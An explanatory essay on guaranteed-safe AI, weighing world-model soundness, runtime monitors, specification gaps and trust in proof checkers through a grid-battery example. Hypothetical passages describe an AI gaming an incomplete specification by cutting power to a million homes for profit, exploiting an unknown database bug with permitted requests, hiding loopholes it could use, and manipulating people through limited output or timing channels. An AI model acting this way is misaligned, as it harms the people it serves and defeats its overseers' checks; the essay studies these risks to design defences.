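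Hatfield-Dodds objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. A developer who proves that a system is safe relative to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the developer listed the threats and asked directly whether each is serious.

### Why traffic is hard to model

Seshia and co-authors, computer scientists who want formal methods to succeed in AI, describe similar difficulties in a much more ordinary setting, a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera and a neural network detect objects ahead, and a controller brakes if the car gets too close to one.

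In older applications of formal verification, such as device drivers, the environment can affect the system only through a well-defined interface. By contrast, the designers of a self-driving car do not know how many cars and pedestrians will be around it, let alone what each will do. The car's sensors capture its surroundings only partly and with noise, and the designers may have overlooked some of the variables that matter.

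The usual remedy for uncertainty is over-approximation, which means modelling every behaviour that might occur, but in traffic this includes too many unlikely ones. If the model lets a car in the next lane swerve across at any moment, a collision is possible however well the controller drives. The verifier then reports many accidents that would almost never happen, and the designers learn nothing about the controller. Seshia and co-authors conclude that a traffic model needs probabilities wherever they can be estimated reliably. The model must also represent the uncertainty in those estimates, because they will be imperfect.

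Human drivers and pedestrians make open environments harder to model. Models that experts write by hand miss much of the variety in how people behave, while models learned from data depend heavily on which features the designers chose to record. Seshia and co-authors suggest starting from an expert's template, fitting it to data from driving simulators and updating it on the road.

They also suggest working backwards. A program would look for the weakest assumptions about traffic that are enough to prove the car safe, and the car would monitor those assumptions as it drives. If the proof depends on the vehicle ahead braking no harder than some limit, the car can watch for harder braking and respond. Researchers have extracted such assumptions in simple cases. The approach reduces what the designers must model, but it cannot help when the weakest sufficient assumption is false on an ordinary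 road.

### A model can be sound without being exact

Ammann agrees that no model copies the world perfectly, but replies that a guarantee needs only a sound model, which can be very inexact. For example, a claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature.

Much of the complaint about starting states can be answered the same way. A barrier certificate covers a set of starting points, so it doesn't require the exact starting point that an exact prediction would. For the battery controller, engineers need to know that the frequency and charge levels start within certain ranges, which they can check with their meters.

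Ammann's model also has to combine two kinds of uncertainty, because engineers may have good evidence about how likely some events are and none about others. *Imprecise probability* methods can represent both by using sets of distributions, like those in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition.

Suppose records show that the chance of losing a large power station in any given hour is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new tariff, so the model allows demand to follow any path within a fixed band and assigns no probabilities to the paths. The verifier then shows that, for every path, grid frequency leaves its limits after at most 1% of such losses and at no other time. The hourly risk of leaving the limits is therefore at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. This figure uses the worst failure rate in the range and the worst demand path, so it doesn't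 require predicting which path demand will take.

Dickson says supporters hope to prove failure rates of zero, and contrasts this with the rough estimates engineers normally work with. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proved upper limit of 1% is neither a certainty nor a mere estimate. This answers Dickson's description of the plan but not the deeper objection, because the 1% limit is still proved only for the model.

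A model also doesn't have to include every detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, and the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to reproduce. Adding three springs to the simulated bat approximated this contact well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann concedes that this simplification has no proven error bound. A robot can win most of its games with a model that is occasionally wrong, so the example shows that simple models can be useful but not that they can be sound.

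### What a wider bound costs

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds rejects its central claim, calling it "risible" to suggest that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but it isn't useful because no controller is safe in it.

A variation on the earlier frequency example shows the trade-off. The deviation x from 50 hertz again starts at zero, and each second the controller removes a tenth of it. Changes in supply and demand now then push x up or down by at most w, and the engineers make no assumption about how likely different pushes are. After one second, x is at most w in either direction. After two seconds it is at most w + 0.9w, and after three at most w + 0.9w + 0.81w. The sum never exceeds 10w, so the engineers can guarantee that the frequency always stays within 10w of 50 hertz. The unsafe limit is still a deviation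 of 0.8 hertz.

| Largest push per second (w) | Guaranteed range of frequency | Rules out unsafe states? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 49.7 to 50.3 Hz | Yes |
| 0.05 Hz | 49.5 to 50.5 Hz | Yes |
| 0.1 Hz | 49 to 51 Hz | No |
| 0.2 Hz | 48 to 52 Hz | No |
| 0.5 Hz | 45 to 55 Hz | No |

The controller is the same in every row. The guarantee in the last row is the most likely to be true, but it is useless because a grid at 45 hertz would be far outside its safe limits. A gatekeeper using any of the last three rows would reject the controller, even if the controller would never have caused trouble in practice.

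Probabilities can help in some of these cases. With w at 0.1 hertz, frequency takes at least 16 seconds to reach an unsafe level, and it gets there that fast only if every push is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the direction of each push were decided by an independent coin toss, 16 pushes in a row would all be downward about once in 65,000 attempts.

But whether households act independently depends on how people behave. Suppose each of a million households raises or lowers its demand by about one kilowatt. If they act independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about a thousand kilowatts, because random variation grows with the square root of the number of households. If they all react to the same event in the same way, the total moves by a million kilowatts, or one gigawatt, as much as the loss of a power station in the first example.

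Grid engineers have decades of records showing how correlated demand is, and the capacity of the cables limits the worst case. They can defend a value of w that is wide enough to be believable and narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds's claim is too strong if it covers systems like this one. The claim is much harder to rebut for settings that have neither good records nor physical limits.

### A checked backup plan for every order

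Ammann also argues that a wrong model need not lead to disaster, because engineers can build further defences around it. One such defence is the *black-box simplex* design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues developed it for machines such as drones and aircraft in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). It is a detailed version of the arrangement in which each order needs its own evidence that the grid can still return to safety.

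The design has three parts. An AI proposes orders, a planner extends each order into a complete backup plan, and a decision module checks the plan. Only the decision module has to be correct. For the batteries, it would work like this every second:

1. The AI reads the state of the grid and proposes an order, for example to charge at 300 megawatts.
2. The planner writes a sequence that starts with this order and ends somewhere safe, for example 300 megawatts, then 100, then zero from that point on.
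3. The decision module calculates every state that the world model allows while the batteries follow the plan. It accepts the plan only if all of those states are safe, including those after the last order, which the batteries repeat indefinitely.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the one in storage. If it fails, or the calculation takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The batteries carry out the first order in the stored plan, and the decision module deletes that order unless it is the only one left.

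Suppose the 300-megawatt plan passes and the batteries carry out its first order. A power station then fails, and the AI proposes charging at 800 megawatts, which is dangerous. The planner cannot find a safe continuation, so the decision module rejects the new plan and sends the old plan's next order, 100 megawatts, followed a second later by zero. The old plan is still safe because the decision module already checked it against every event in the model, including the failure of that power station.

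Mehmood and colleagues prove that this always works if the first stored plan is safe and the decision module is correct. At each step, the system either continues with its safe plan or replaces it with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan, whatever the AI and the planner do. A decision module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the AI's own orders always take effect if those orders always leave a way back to safety and the planner and decision module find a safe plan whenever one exists.

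In one case study of the black-box simplex design, 15 F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks fly across a circle. Two of the aircraft collide when the networks act alone, but all 15 stay at least 1,500 feet apart with the simplex design.

Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied a related design to a small local electricity grid. They used the barrier certificate of a verified backup controller to determine when that controller must take over from a neural network. The grid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

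These designs greatly reduce how much people have to trust the AI, but not how much they have to trust the world model, which the decision module uses to calculate which states are possible. Mehmood and colleagues explicitly assume an accurate model and do not consider this a heavy burden, since conventional control theory assumes the same. That assumption is reasonable for aircraft, but it is the point in dispute for Dickson's examples.

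The design also needs a safe state to fall back to. A car can pull over and an aircraft can circle, but operators can't pause a national grid. Setting the batteries to zero is safe only if the grid's other reserves can manage without them, and the world model has to be accurate about that too.

### Monitors and short guarantees

A runtime monitor, by contrast, tests the world model itself. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but argues that it would be pointless if supporters really had a guarantee. This objection is less convincing, because the guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and a monitor checks for evidence that it isn't.

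Whether the warning comes in time matters more. If three gigawatts of generation disappeared and the model had allowed for the loss of only one, frequency would fall from 50 to 49.2 hertz in about 1.3 seconds if nothing responded. A monitor that took one reading a second might get only one useful reading before the limit. Faster measurements would help, and a grid has other reserves that give it more time. But a backup controller cannot call back a harmful message or a dangerous piece of DNA once it has left the system, so the model has to be right beforehand.

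Dickson objects that guarantees might hold only "over short periods of time". Ammann replies that such guarantees can still be enough if the system must pass a new check before it continues, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Mehmood and colleagues describe a design that does this by making a new plan every second and keeping an old one to fall back on.

Covering a short period makes a proof easier, but does not by itself make the model more reliable. At the same rate of model error per second, twenty-four consecutive hourly certificates carry as much risk as one certificate for the whole day. Renewal reduces the risk only if somebody tests the model against new measurements during each period and refuses to renew the certificate when the model predicts them poorly.

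### Measuring how wrong a model can be

If the case for guaranteed-safe AI depends on sound models, supporters need a way to show that a particular model is sound. Researchers have made progress on this for machines. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) adds adjustable margins of error to the starting state, inputs and equations of an ordinary model of a machine. An optimisation program then finds the smallest margins that let the model reproduce every recorded run.

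More recorded runs give more confidence about the next one. If the program adjusts d margins to fit n runs, the average chance that a new run falls outside the model is at most d / (n + 1). A stronger version of the bound also limits the risk of having collected an unlucky set of runs. For a pendulum with five margins, 500 runs are enough to show, with more than 99.9999% confidence, that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Showing at least 98% coverage takes about 1,160 runs.

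Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested the method on simulations of a pendulum and a small drone and on measurements from an industrial robot. In 2,400 pendulum trials, coverage fell below a 99%-confidence bound five times, while the theory permits about 24. Their models also covered new behaviour more reliably than models from simpler methods, without much larger margins.

This is evidence that engineers can bound a model's error, but the bound is much looser than critical infrastructure needs. To bring the average chance of a surprise down to one in a million with five margins, the formula requires about five million runs, which would take nine and a half years to record at one a minute. A surprise is not necessarily harmful, so the risk of harm could be much lower, but nobody can collect five million examples of large faults on a national grid.

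The method also assumes that the recorded runs are independent samples from the conditions in which people will use the model. A new AI controller can break this assumption by running the batteries in ways that no earlier controller tried, which takes the grid into states that are rare or absent in the old records. A bound on the rate of surprises also does not limit how bad the worst one is. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) makes a similar point about safety guarantees that rest on sampled runs.

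Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used the same approach for a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight braking tests at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. A single conventional model fitted the tests poorly because the brake behaved differently in each. A model with margins, fitted to six of the tests, also covered the other two.

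Even so, they say that eight tests are far too few for a useful guarantee. If six margins needed fitting, for example, the formula would guarantee an average coverage of only one third. The guarantee would also apply only to conditions like those in the tests. After an engineer changes the brake's hardware or software, there is no statistical guarantee until someone has made enough new measurements. In the meantime, engineers can widen the margins by judgement.

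Their most useful result for large systems is a theorem about combining models. If the model of each part covers everything that part can do, connecting the models in the same way as the parts gives a model that covers everything the whole system can do. Different teams could therefore model the batteries, the network and the power stations separately. The combined model again gives a looser bound, because it is usually more cautious than one fitted to the whole system.

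Other methods replace the statistical assumption with a physical one. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) reviews guarantees that depend on a limit to how sharply a system's behaviour can change between similar states. With such a limit, one measurement also bounds the behaviour of all nearby states, including the worst case. Physics may supply the limit for a motor, but it is hard to see where one would come from for a person reading a message, because changing one word can reverse the response. Samari and colleagues also report that the mismatch between a learned model and the real system remains difficult to quantify.

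Large neural world models, which learn to predict what a camera will see next, do not remove the problem. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe to act on. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a plausible prediction may be too imprecise for a safety decision. A model can predict nearly every frame of video correctly and still miss a pedestrian.

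### Three ways to refuse a dangerous DNA order

Both sides have argued about machines that make DNA to order and must refuse to make anything dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson takes this to mean a proof that a given sequence will not harm people. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a body requires simulating both in full for years.

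In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating a body for a year would therefore take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were that simple and did not interact. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

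Ammann replies that refusing dangerous orders does not require a precise prediction. A virus cannot infect someone without entering their cells, so a screen could refuse every sequence unless it can rule out that the product would help a virus do so. The screen would not need to predict how ill anyone would become. Ammann accepts that this over-approximation of which sequences are dangerous would block some helpful gene therapies.

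The logic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the screen never clears a sequence that has the property and every harm the operator cares about depends on that property. Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Dickson points out that DNA can cause harm in more than one way, so a screen for viruses would not detect every dangerous sequence.

Omohundro gives an even simpler answer in a comment on the same reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would make only those. Omohundro says the 2023 paper never proposed automatically judging which sequences are safe. Dickson's reading was natural given the paper's wording, but the list is a much stronger proposal.

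With a list, the theorem is only that the machine's output always matches an approved entry. Proving this requires a model of the machine, but not of viruses or human bodies. The theorem resembles the earlier rule that the controller never orders a battery to exceed its rated power.

The drawback is that the list excludes nearly everything new. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of just 20 DNA letters, so a list of a million would cover about one in a million, and the share shrinks rapidly as sequences get longer. That may be acceptable for a machine that fills routine orders, but a laboratory designing new medicines could hardly use it. The list also relies on the board to judge which sequences are harmful. If the board approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and this won't contradict the theorem.

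Dickson is right that nobody can simulate the outcome, but the other two answers show that a safe refusal does not require simulating it. Of those two, only Omohundro's requires no new biology.

### Over-approximating a human mind

Ammann presents guaranteed-safe AI as a way to use systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, partly because they might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on the reply asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

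Ammann had already conceded part of this. The reply describes the approach as poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on individual behaviour that does not average out. The battery controller is an easier case because it deals with the total demand of millions of people and does not have to persuade any of them.

Another commenter answers the question by limiting how much the AI can communicate. Ammann had suggested requiring proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI then has two options, to give that solution or to decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,023 solutions were acceptable, the AI would have 1,024 options including refusal, and its choice could convey up to 10 bits. The commenter proposes assuming that manipulating a person takes at least N bits, and cutting off access to the system before it has conveyed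 N bits in total.

This does over-approximate a mind, because it treats every person as open to manipulation once the limit is reached, without predicting how anyone thinks. But a low limit would rule out ordinary conversation. Even at one bit per character, a 2,000-character reply could carry 2,000 bits, as much as 200 of those 10-bit choices.

The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for N, and that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand bits over a year. The AI might also send extra information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses, so the limit would have to cover those too. And counting bits restricts only the AI's choice between answers. If the one correct answer to a question is harmful to the person who reads it, the AI can give that answer without exceeding the limit.

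## The view that specifying safety is the constraint

A proof checker accepts any valid proof that a system meets its specification, even if the specification is bad. If the specification leaves out some kind of harm, no improvement in theorem proving or world modelling will fix that. People who think specification is the constraint expect this to matter more as proofs get easier to produce, because many more systems will then have certificates. Ammann writes in ARIA's May 2026 plan that as trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, people will need to understand and audit them carefully.

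Proving can expose mistakes in a specification, as it did hundreds of times for seL4, but it does so much more readily when the specification requires too much than when it requires too little. Requiring too much makes the proof fail, so somebody investigates, whereas requiring too little makes the proof easier and gives nobody a reason to look again.

### Stating what a program should do

Even a one-line request can describe two incompatible programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. An AI could write either program and prove it correct against a matching specification, but only the user knows which one they wanted.

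In Lahiri's view, the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software is the *intent gap*, the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Developers increasingly accept code without reading it, so they no longer catch misunderstandings in review. Lahiri proposes *intent formalization*, in which AI translates an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. The simplest specifications are single tests, others are rules that must hold for every input, and the most complete are descriptions in a specialised language from which a tool can generate the program.

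Somebody then has to check the specification, and Lahiri says there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Examples of inputs with their correct outputs can help, because a good specification accepts each correct output and rejects incorrect altered versions of it. Lahiri measures a specification's *completeness* as the share of these altered outputs that it rejects.

GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the numbers that two lists have in common. It required every number in the result to appear in both lists, and no number to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it as strong. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, but the specification also accepts 2 alone or an empty list. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore satisfy it, and the proof would be very short. The corrected version requires a number to be in the result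 if and only if it is in both lists. Lahiri's automated checks found this gap, along with several labelling errors that human reviewers had missed.

Another tool, TiCoder, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for an input on which they produce different outputs. It asks the user whether a particular output is right and discards the programs that conflict with the answer. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications and provably correct parsers, which are programs that read such data. AI-written rules also caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

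These results are encouraging, but most come from short, self-contained functions or from formats that already had a written standard. Lahiri lists real-world software as an open problem and asks what such a rule would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, is more pessimistic. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most software has no coherent specification. The paper imagines aliens who threaten to destroy humanity unless they receive a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. Mathematicians could produce one at enormous expense, because they know what a compiler should do. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could say precisely what that meant. Compilers, microkernels and cryptographic libraries are unusual because they have clear boundaries and simple mathematical descriptions that people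 agree on and rarely need to change.

PDF should be easier to specify than a browser because it has a well-maintained standard. But users blame their PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, and each does it a little differently. Galois couldn't say whether most files in a large collection were good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification didn't match existing readers or settle how they ought to behave. Galois expects that once proofs are easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, "then find that we're stuck".

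The 123 libraries that Claude verified in October 2026 show that part of this problem can be avoided, because stating that a library never crashes doesn't require a full description of the library. A PDF reader could carry the same guarantee even if nobody can define a PDF. Galois cites the Rust programming language's guarantee against memory errors as a useful limited specification. Galois's argument is therefore strongest against proofs that a program does its whole job correctly. Guaranteed-safe AI instead needs proofs that a system's effects are acceptable, which can be even harder to state.

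### Stating that a program harms nothing else

A commenter on Dickson's essay, who likes the idea of proof-carrying code, asks how anyone would specify that a program must not trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The program sends only ordinary requests that the server should handle, but one sequence of them triggers the bug, and the server crashes or loses data.

A proof about the program alone cannot exclude this. The program could send exactly the same requests in two worlds, with the server's owner having fixed the bug in only one of them. Any statement about the program's behaviour alone would be true in both worlds or false in both, but the harm would occur only where the bug remains. To rule out the harm, the specification has to mention the server, and the proof needs a model of the server detailed enough to include a bug that nobody has found. Testing every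 sequence of requests is infeasible, because 100 kinds of request give 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of 20, and the program may be able to reach thousands of different servers.

Engineers usually deal with this by dividing the responsibility. The program must send only requests that the database's published rules allow, and the server must handle every such request safely. Different teams can then prove the two halves separately. This is sensible between two companies, but a powerful AI might discover the server's bug and deliberately trigger it with a permitted sequence of requests, destroying the owner's data while still meeting its own specification.

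In the same discussion, Omohundro says the aim is to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. In this example, that would mean proving that the server meets its half of the arrangement. Recent proofs about existing software make this much more plausible than it was in 2024. But the approach protects only what somebody has verified. The commenter expects biology to be far harder than databases, and nobody can rewrite human cells to meet a specification.

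Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss deliberately cautious specifications, which rule out all harm but also rule out much that is harmless. One such specification would require that the AI have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. That would protect the database and everything else, but a battery controller has to influence the grid to be useful.

### Two specifications for the batteries

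Suppose the operator also lets the battery controller disconnect customers in an emergency. An engineer writes specification A, which requires frequency to stay between 49.2 and 50.5 hertz after any single fault on an agreed list.

A one-gigawatt power station then fails. The batteries could replace its output, but the AI keeps them full because electricity will sell for more that evening. Instead, it immediately cuts off a million homes, each using one kilowatt. Supply matches demand again and frequency stays within its limits. The certificate is valid, and the world model and the checker have both worked correctly.

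Specification A is incomplete. A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because the situation it describes never arises. One example is "Whenever the controller raises a low-frequency alarm, the batteries discharge within one second." A controller that never raises the alarm satisfies this rule, even while charging the batteries as the frequency collapses. The rule should refer to the measured frequency, which the AI can't switch off.

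Specification B is better. After any single fault on the list, it requires that:

- frequency stays between 49.2 and 50.5 hertz;
- voltage stays within 5% of its normal value everywhere on the network;
- the controller disconnects customers only if the batteries cannot cover the loss, and never disconnects a hospital;
- the batteries keep enough charge to deal with a second fault.

Cutting off a million homes to save the batteries breaks the third rule, so no valid certificate for that order exists.

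Lahiri's method of altering correct outputs gives a rough way to compare the two specifications. Four altered versions of the correct response to the fault charge the batteries instead of discharging them, disconnect customers unnecessarily, drive the voltage in one region 10% too high, and leave the batteries nearly empty, respectively. A rejects only the first, so its completeness is 25%. B rejects all four and scores 100%. But the same person chose the rules and the alterations, so B's perfect score covers only the harms that person thought of.

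An experienced engineer might have missed the voltage rule. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* describes the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as the first of its kind, so someone who had written a rule for the cause of every earlier blackout could have left out high voltage. According to Digital Substation, voltage on the 400-kilovolt network rose above 435 kilovolts, about 9% above the nominal level.

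Some faults will also be too large for the controller to obey every rule. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" of rules with an order of priority, and a smaller set of core rules for the backup system. An operator could do the same for B, but would have to decide in advance whether, for example, protecting a transformer matters more than keeping a town's lights on.

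A powerful AI makes any remaining gap in the specification more dangerous. Suppose that one in a million of the orders that B permits is harmful. A controller that chose permitted orders at random would seldom pick a harmful one, but a controller that searched millions of them for the most profitable might well do so, if the harm came from neglecting something that costs money and that B doesn't mention. The chance of harm therefore depends on the AI's goals as well as on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by requiring that a specification can be fully satisfied, so that the AI gains nothing by pursuing it further. But the AI still has other goals, such as profit, which may lead it to the limit of what the specification allows.

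### Simpler specifications and where they fail

Ammann replies that nobody has to write down everything people value. A *reach-avoid* specification can list the states that the system must not enter and, separately, what it should achieve. For example, after a fault, a power grid's frequency must return to between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz within a minute, without leaving the range from 49.2 to 50.5. Formally, the system must enter a goal set by some time T ≤ 60 seconds and stay out of a forbidden set at every moment up to T.

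Reach-avoid specifications suit harms that instruments can measure. They can also cover harms that build up over time, if the engineers add a variable to the state, such as the number of hours each district has spent without power this year. They fail when nobody can say which states belong in the forbidden set. For the database, that set would contain every state in which the unknown bug takes effect, and for a chatbot it would contain states of the user's mind. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but proving that the AI complies would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

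It may be enough to verify that a backup controller can always bring the system back to safety, as in the black-box simplex design. Ammann points out that this is easier to prove than the safety of everything the AI might do. But the specification is not much easier to write, because somebody still has to define safety. Under specification A, a million homes without power count as safe, so the backup would have nothing to correct. A backup also cannot undo lasting harm, such as the death of someone whose ventilator stopped.

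Ammann suggests using AI to find gaps, as do Dalrymple and colleagues. The AI would generate surprising cases that a specification allows, or cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Suppose one version of B limits power cuts to 100,000 homes at a time, and another limits each cut to two hours. Cutting off a million homes for half an hour satisfies only the two-hour version, while cutting off 50,000 homes for two days satisfies only the other. Most people would find it easier to judge these cases than to compare two formulas.

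People may not know whether a specification should allow some behaviour. When Galois asks its clients, a typical reply is that they haven't thought about that situation. Comparing two candidate specifications reveals only the points on which they differ, so if neither mentions voltage, the comparison won't bring it up.

A small program can check a proof from an untrusted AI, but no program can check that the AI has reported every serious gap in a specification. An AI that stood to gain from a loophole could leave it off the list. Asking several independent systems makes such an omission less likely to succeed, but even if none of them reports a gap, that does not prove there are none.

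Another way to simplify the specification is to compare the results of using the AI with those of doing nothing. Ammann's 2026 plan mentions an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Harm that would have happened anyway, such as storm damage, then doesn't count against the AI, and nobody has to define an ideal outcome.

Whether a specification compares total harm or harm to each person can change the result. Suppose that out of 1,000 storms, five would black out the north of the country if the AI did nothing. With the AI in control, the north keeps its power, but five other storms black out the south. Under a specification that compares the two totals, there is no increase in harm. Under the sample specification in ARIA's original plan, which compares person by person, the blackouts in the south count, with a probability of 5 in 1,000.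 Verifying this requires a model of how each storm would have gone with and without the AI, and records can show only one of the two.

People also have to agree on what doing nothing means. If the batteries are charging at 500 megawatts when a fault occurs, doing nothing could mean switching them off or letting them continue. Letting them continue worsens the situation and so makes the AI look better by comparison. The baseline can also deteriorate as people come to depend on the AI. If the operator closes its reserve power stations, doing nothing might cause a blackout after half of all large faults, and a controller that failed after 40% of them would pass. Comparing the AI with the system it replaced would avoid this, but after some years that system would no longer suit the grid.

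For the database, the baseline gives the right verdict, because the server would have been fine if the program had sent nothing. But the verifier can reach that verdict only if its model of the server includes the bug.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Specification B leaves open whose power the controller should cut first when it must cut someone's, and how small the chance of breaking a rule must be. These are choices about who bears the risk, and people will disagree about them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but says people can manage it through procedures they accept, such as voting.

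Each year NESO reports on which risks to Britain's electricity grid it will guard against and what this will cost. Industry comments, a panel reviews the report, and Ofgem decides. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) traces this procedure to an incident on 9 August 2019 that affected over a million customers.

People with different interests still disagree about the result. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) examined a minimum inertia of 102 gigawatt-seconds, down from 120. At the lower level, losing one gigawatt makes frequency fall by about 0.25 hertz per second instead of 0.21, so the grid depends more on fast backup. Regen's *Electricity Storage Network response to Ofgem's Frequency Risk and Control Report consultation* (2025) supported the main proposals on behalf of storage companies, which sell that backup. In Browne Jacobson's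 *Rising grid constraints costs*, a lawyer who advises on infrastructure criticised Ofgem for lowering the standard despite an expert panel's reservations. A proof could show whether frequency stays above 49.2 hertz in a given model, but not how much risk is worth taking for cheaper electricity.

Frontier AI has no procedure as well established as this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for judging whether a system's total risk is acceptable are underdeveloped, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, often without a safety margin. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate, which has let promoters of AI justify lower safety thresholds by appealing to an arms race. A certificate that limits the risk to one in a million would not answer this criticism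 unless people had reason to accept that figure.

A single probability limit may also be too crude. A specification that limits the probability of any harm to one in 10,000 treats one injury and a thousand deaths alike. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals on the social side of its programme suggests adapting the risk curves common in aviation and nuclear energy, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A specification based on such a curve might allow accidents that kill at least one person to happen once in 1,000 years, but accidents that kill at least 100 only once in a million years.

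Some researchers are studying how to combine conflicting views into one decision. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers deployments that need everyone's consent. Its method proposes mixtures of the available options, and stakeholders say only whether they accept each one. The method eventually finds a mixture that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists.

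Suppose a group of hospitals will accept the AI only if it follows a cautious policy at least 60% of the time, and a group of factories will accept it only if it follows a cheaper policy at least 60% of the time. These shares add up to 120%, so no mixture of the two policies can satisfy both groups. Choo and colleagues say the right response is to improve the options rather than search longer for a compromise. Buying more batteries, for example, might make possible a third policy that both groups accept. Their method assumes that people judge a mixture by its average result, but a hospital that considers the cheaper policy intolerable may refuse to accept it even 40% of the time.

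Requiring everyone's consent also lets one person block a decision that affects millions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose veto power that grows with the size of the group, and mention autonomous energy grids as one application. Each voter ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. A group with a share s of the voters can block an option if no member accepts it and they all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it.

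Suppose 100 people vote on ten rules for deciding who loses power first, and one rule always starts with the same rural district. If 65 people accept that rule, it would pass a simple majority vote. The other 35 can block it if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer the same seven rules to it, because seven is 70% of the ten rules, above the 65% they need.

The outcome depends on which options are on the list. If someone adds five more rules that the 35 like even less, the seven rules they prefer make up only 47% of the list, and the 35 can no longer block the rule. Whoever writes the list therefore has some power over the result, as does whoever decides who may vote.

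## The view that trust in the checker is the constraint

Even with a sound world model and a specification that everyone accepts, a certificate assumes that the checker rejects every invalid proof, that the checker's axioms are consistent, and that the machine controlling the batteries matches the one in the proof. If any of these assumptions is false, the certificate can be worthless. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe a safety proof as moving risk into these assumptions and the definition of safety, rather than removing it. A mistake in a widely used checker is especially serious because it casts doubt on every certificate the checker has accepted, whereas a mistake in one grid model affects only the controllers that rely on it.

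### What a certificate depends on

Lean's proof checker is a program called the *kernel*. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration, describes it as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. A *soundness bug* lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof is enough to prove any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. An AI that could prove 0 = 1 could use that proof to certify a controller that charges the batteries while the frequency collapses.

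Even a perfect kernel relies on its axioms. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in this extended set theory.

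Kang and Kim show that a proof that a program is safe is correct as long as its axioms are consistent. Suppose the axioms prove that a program never breaks a rule, but it breaks the rule after 5,000 steps on some input. Those 5,000 steps are a finite calculation, and the axioms can prove the result of any finite calculation. They would then prove both that the program breaks the rule and that it never does, so they would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency. Stronger axioms may be able to prove it, but then people have to trust the stronger axioms.

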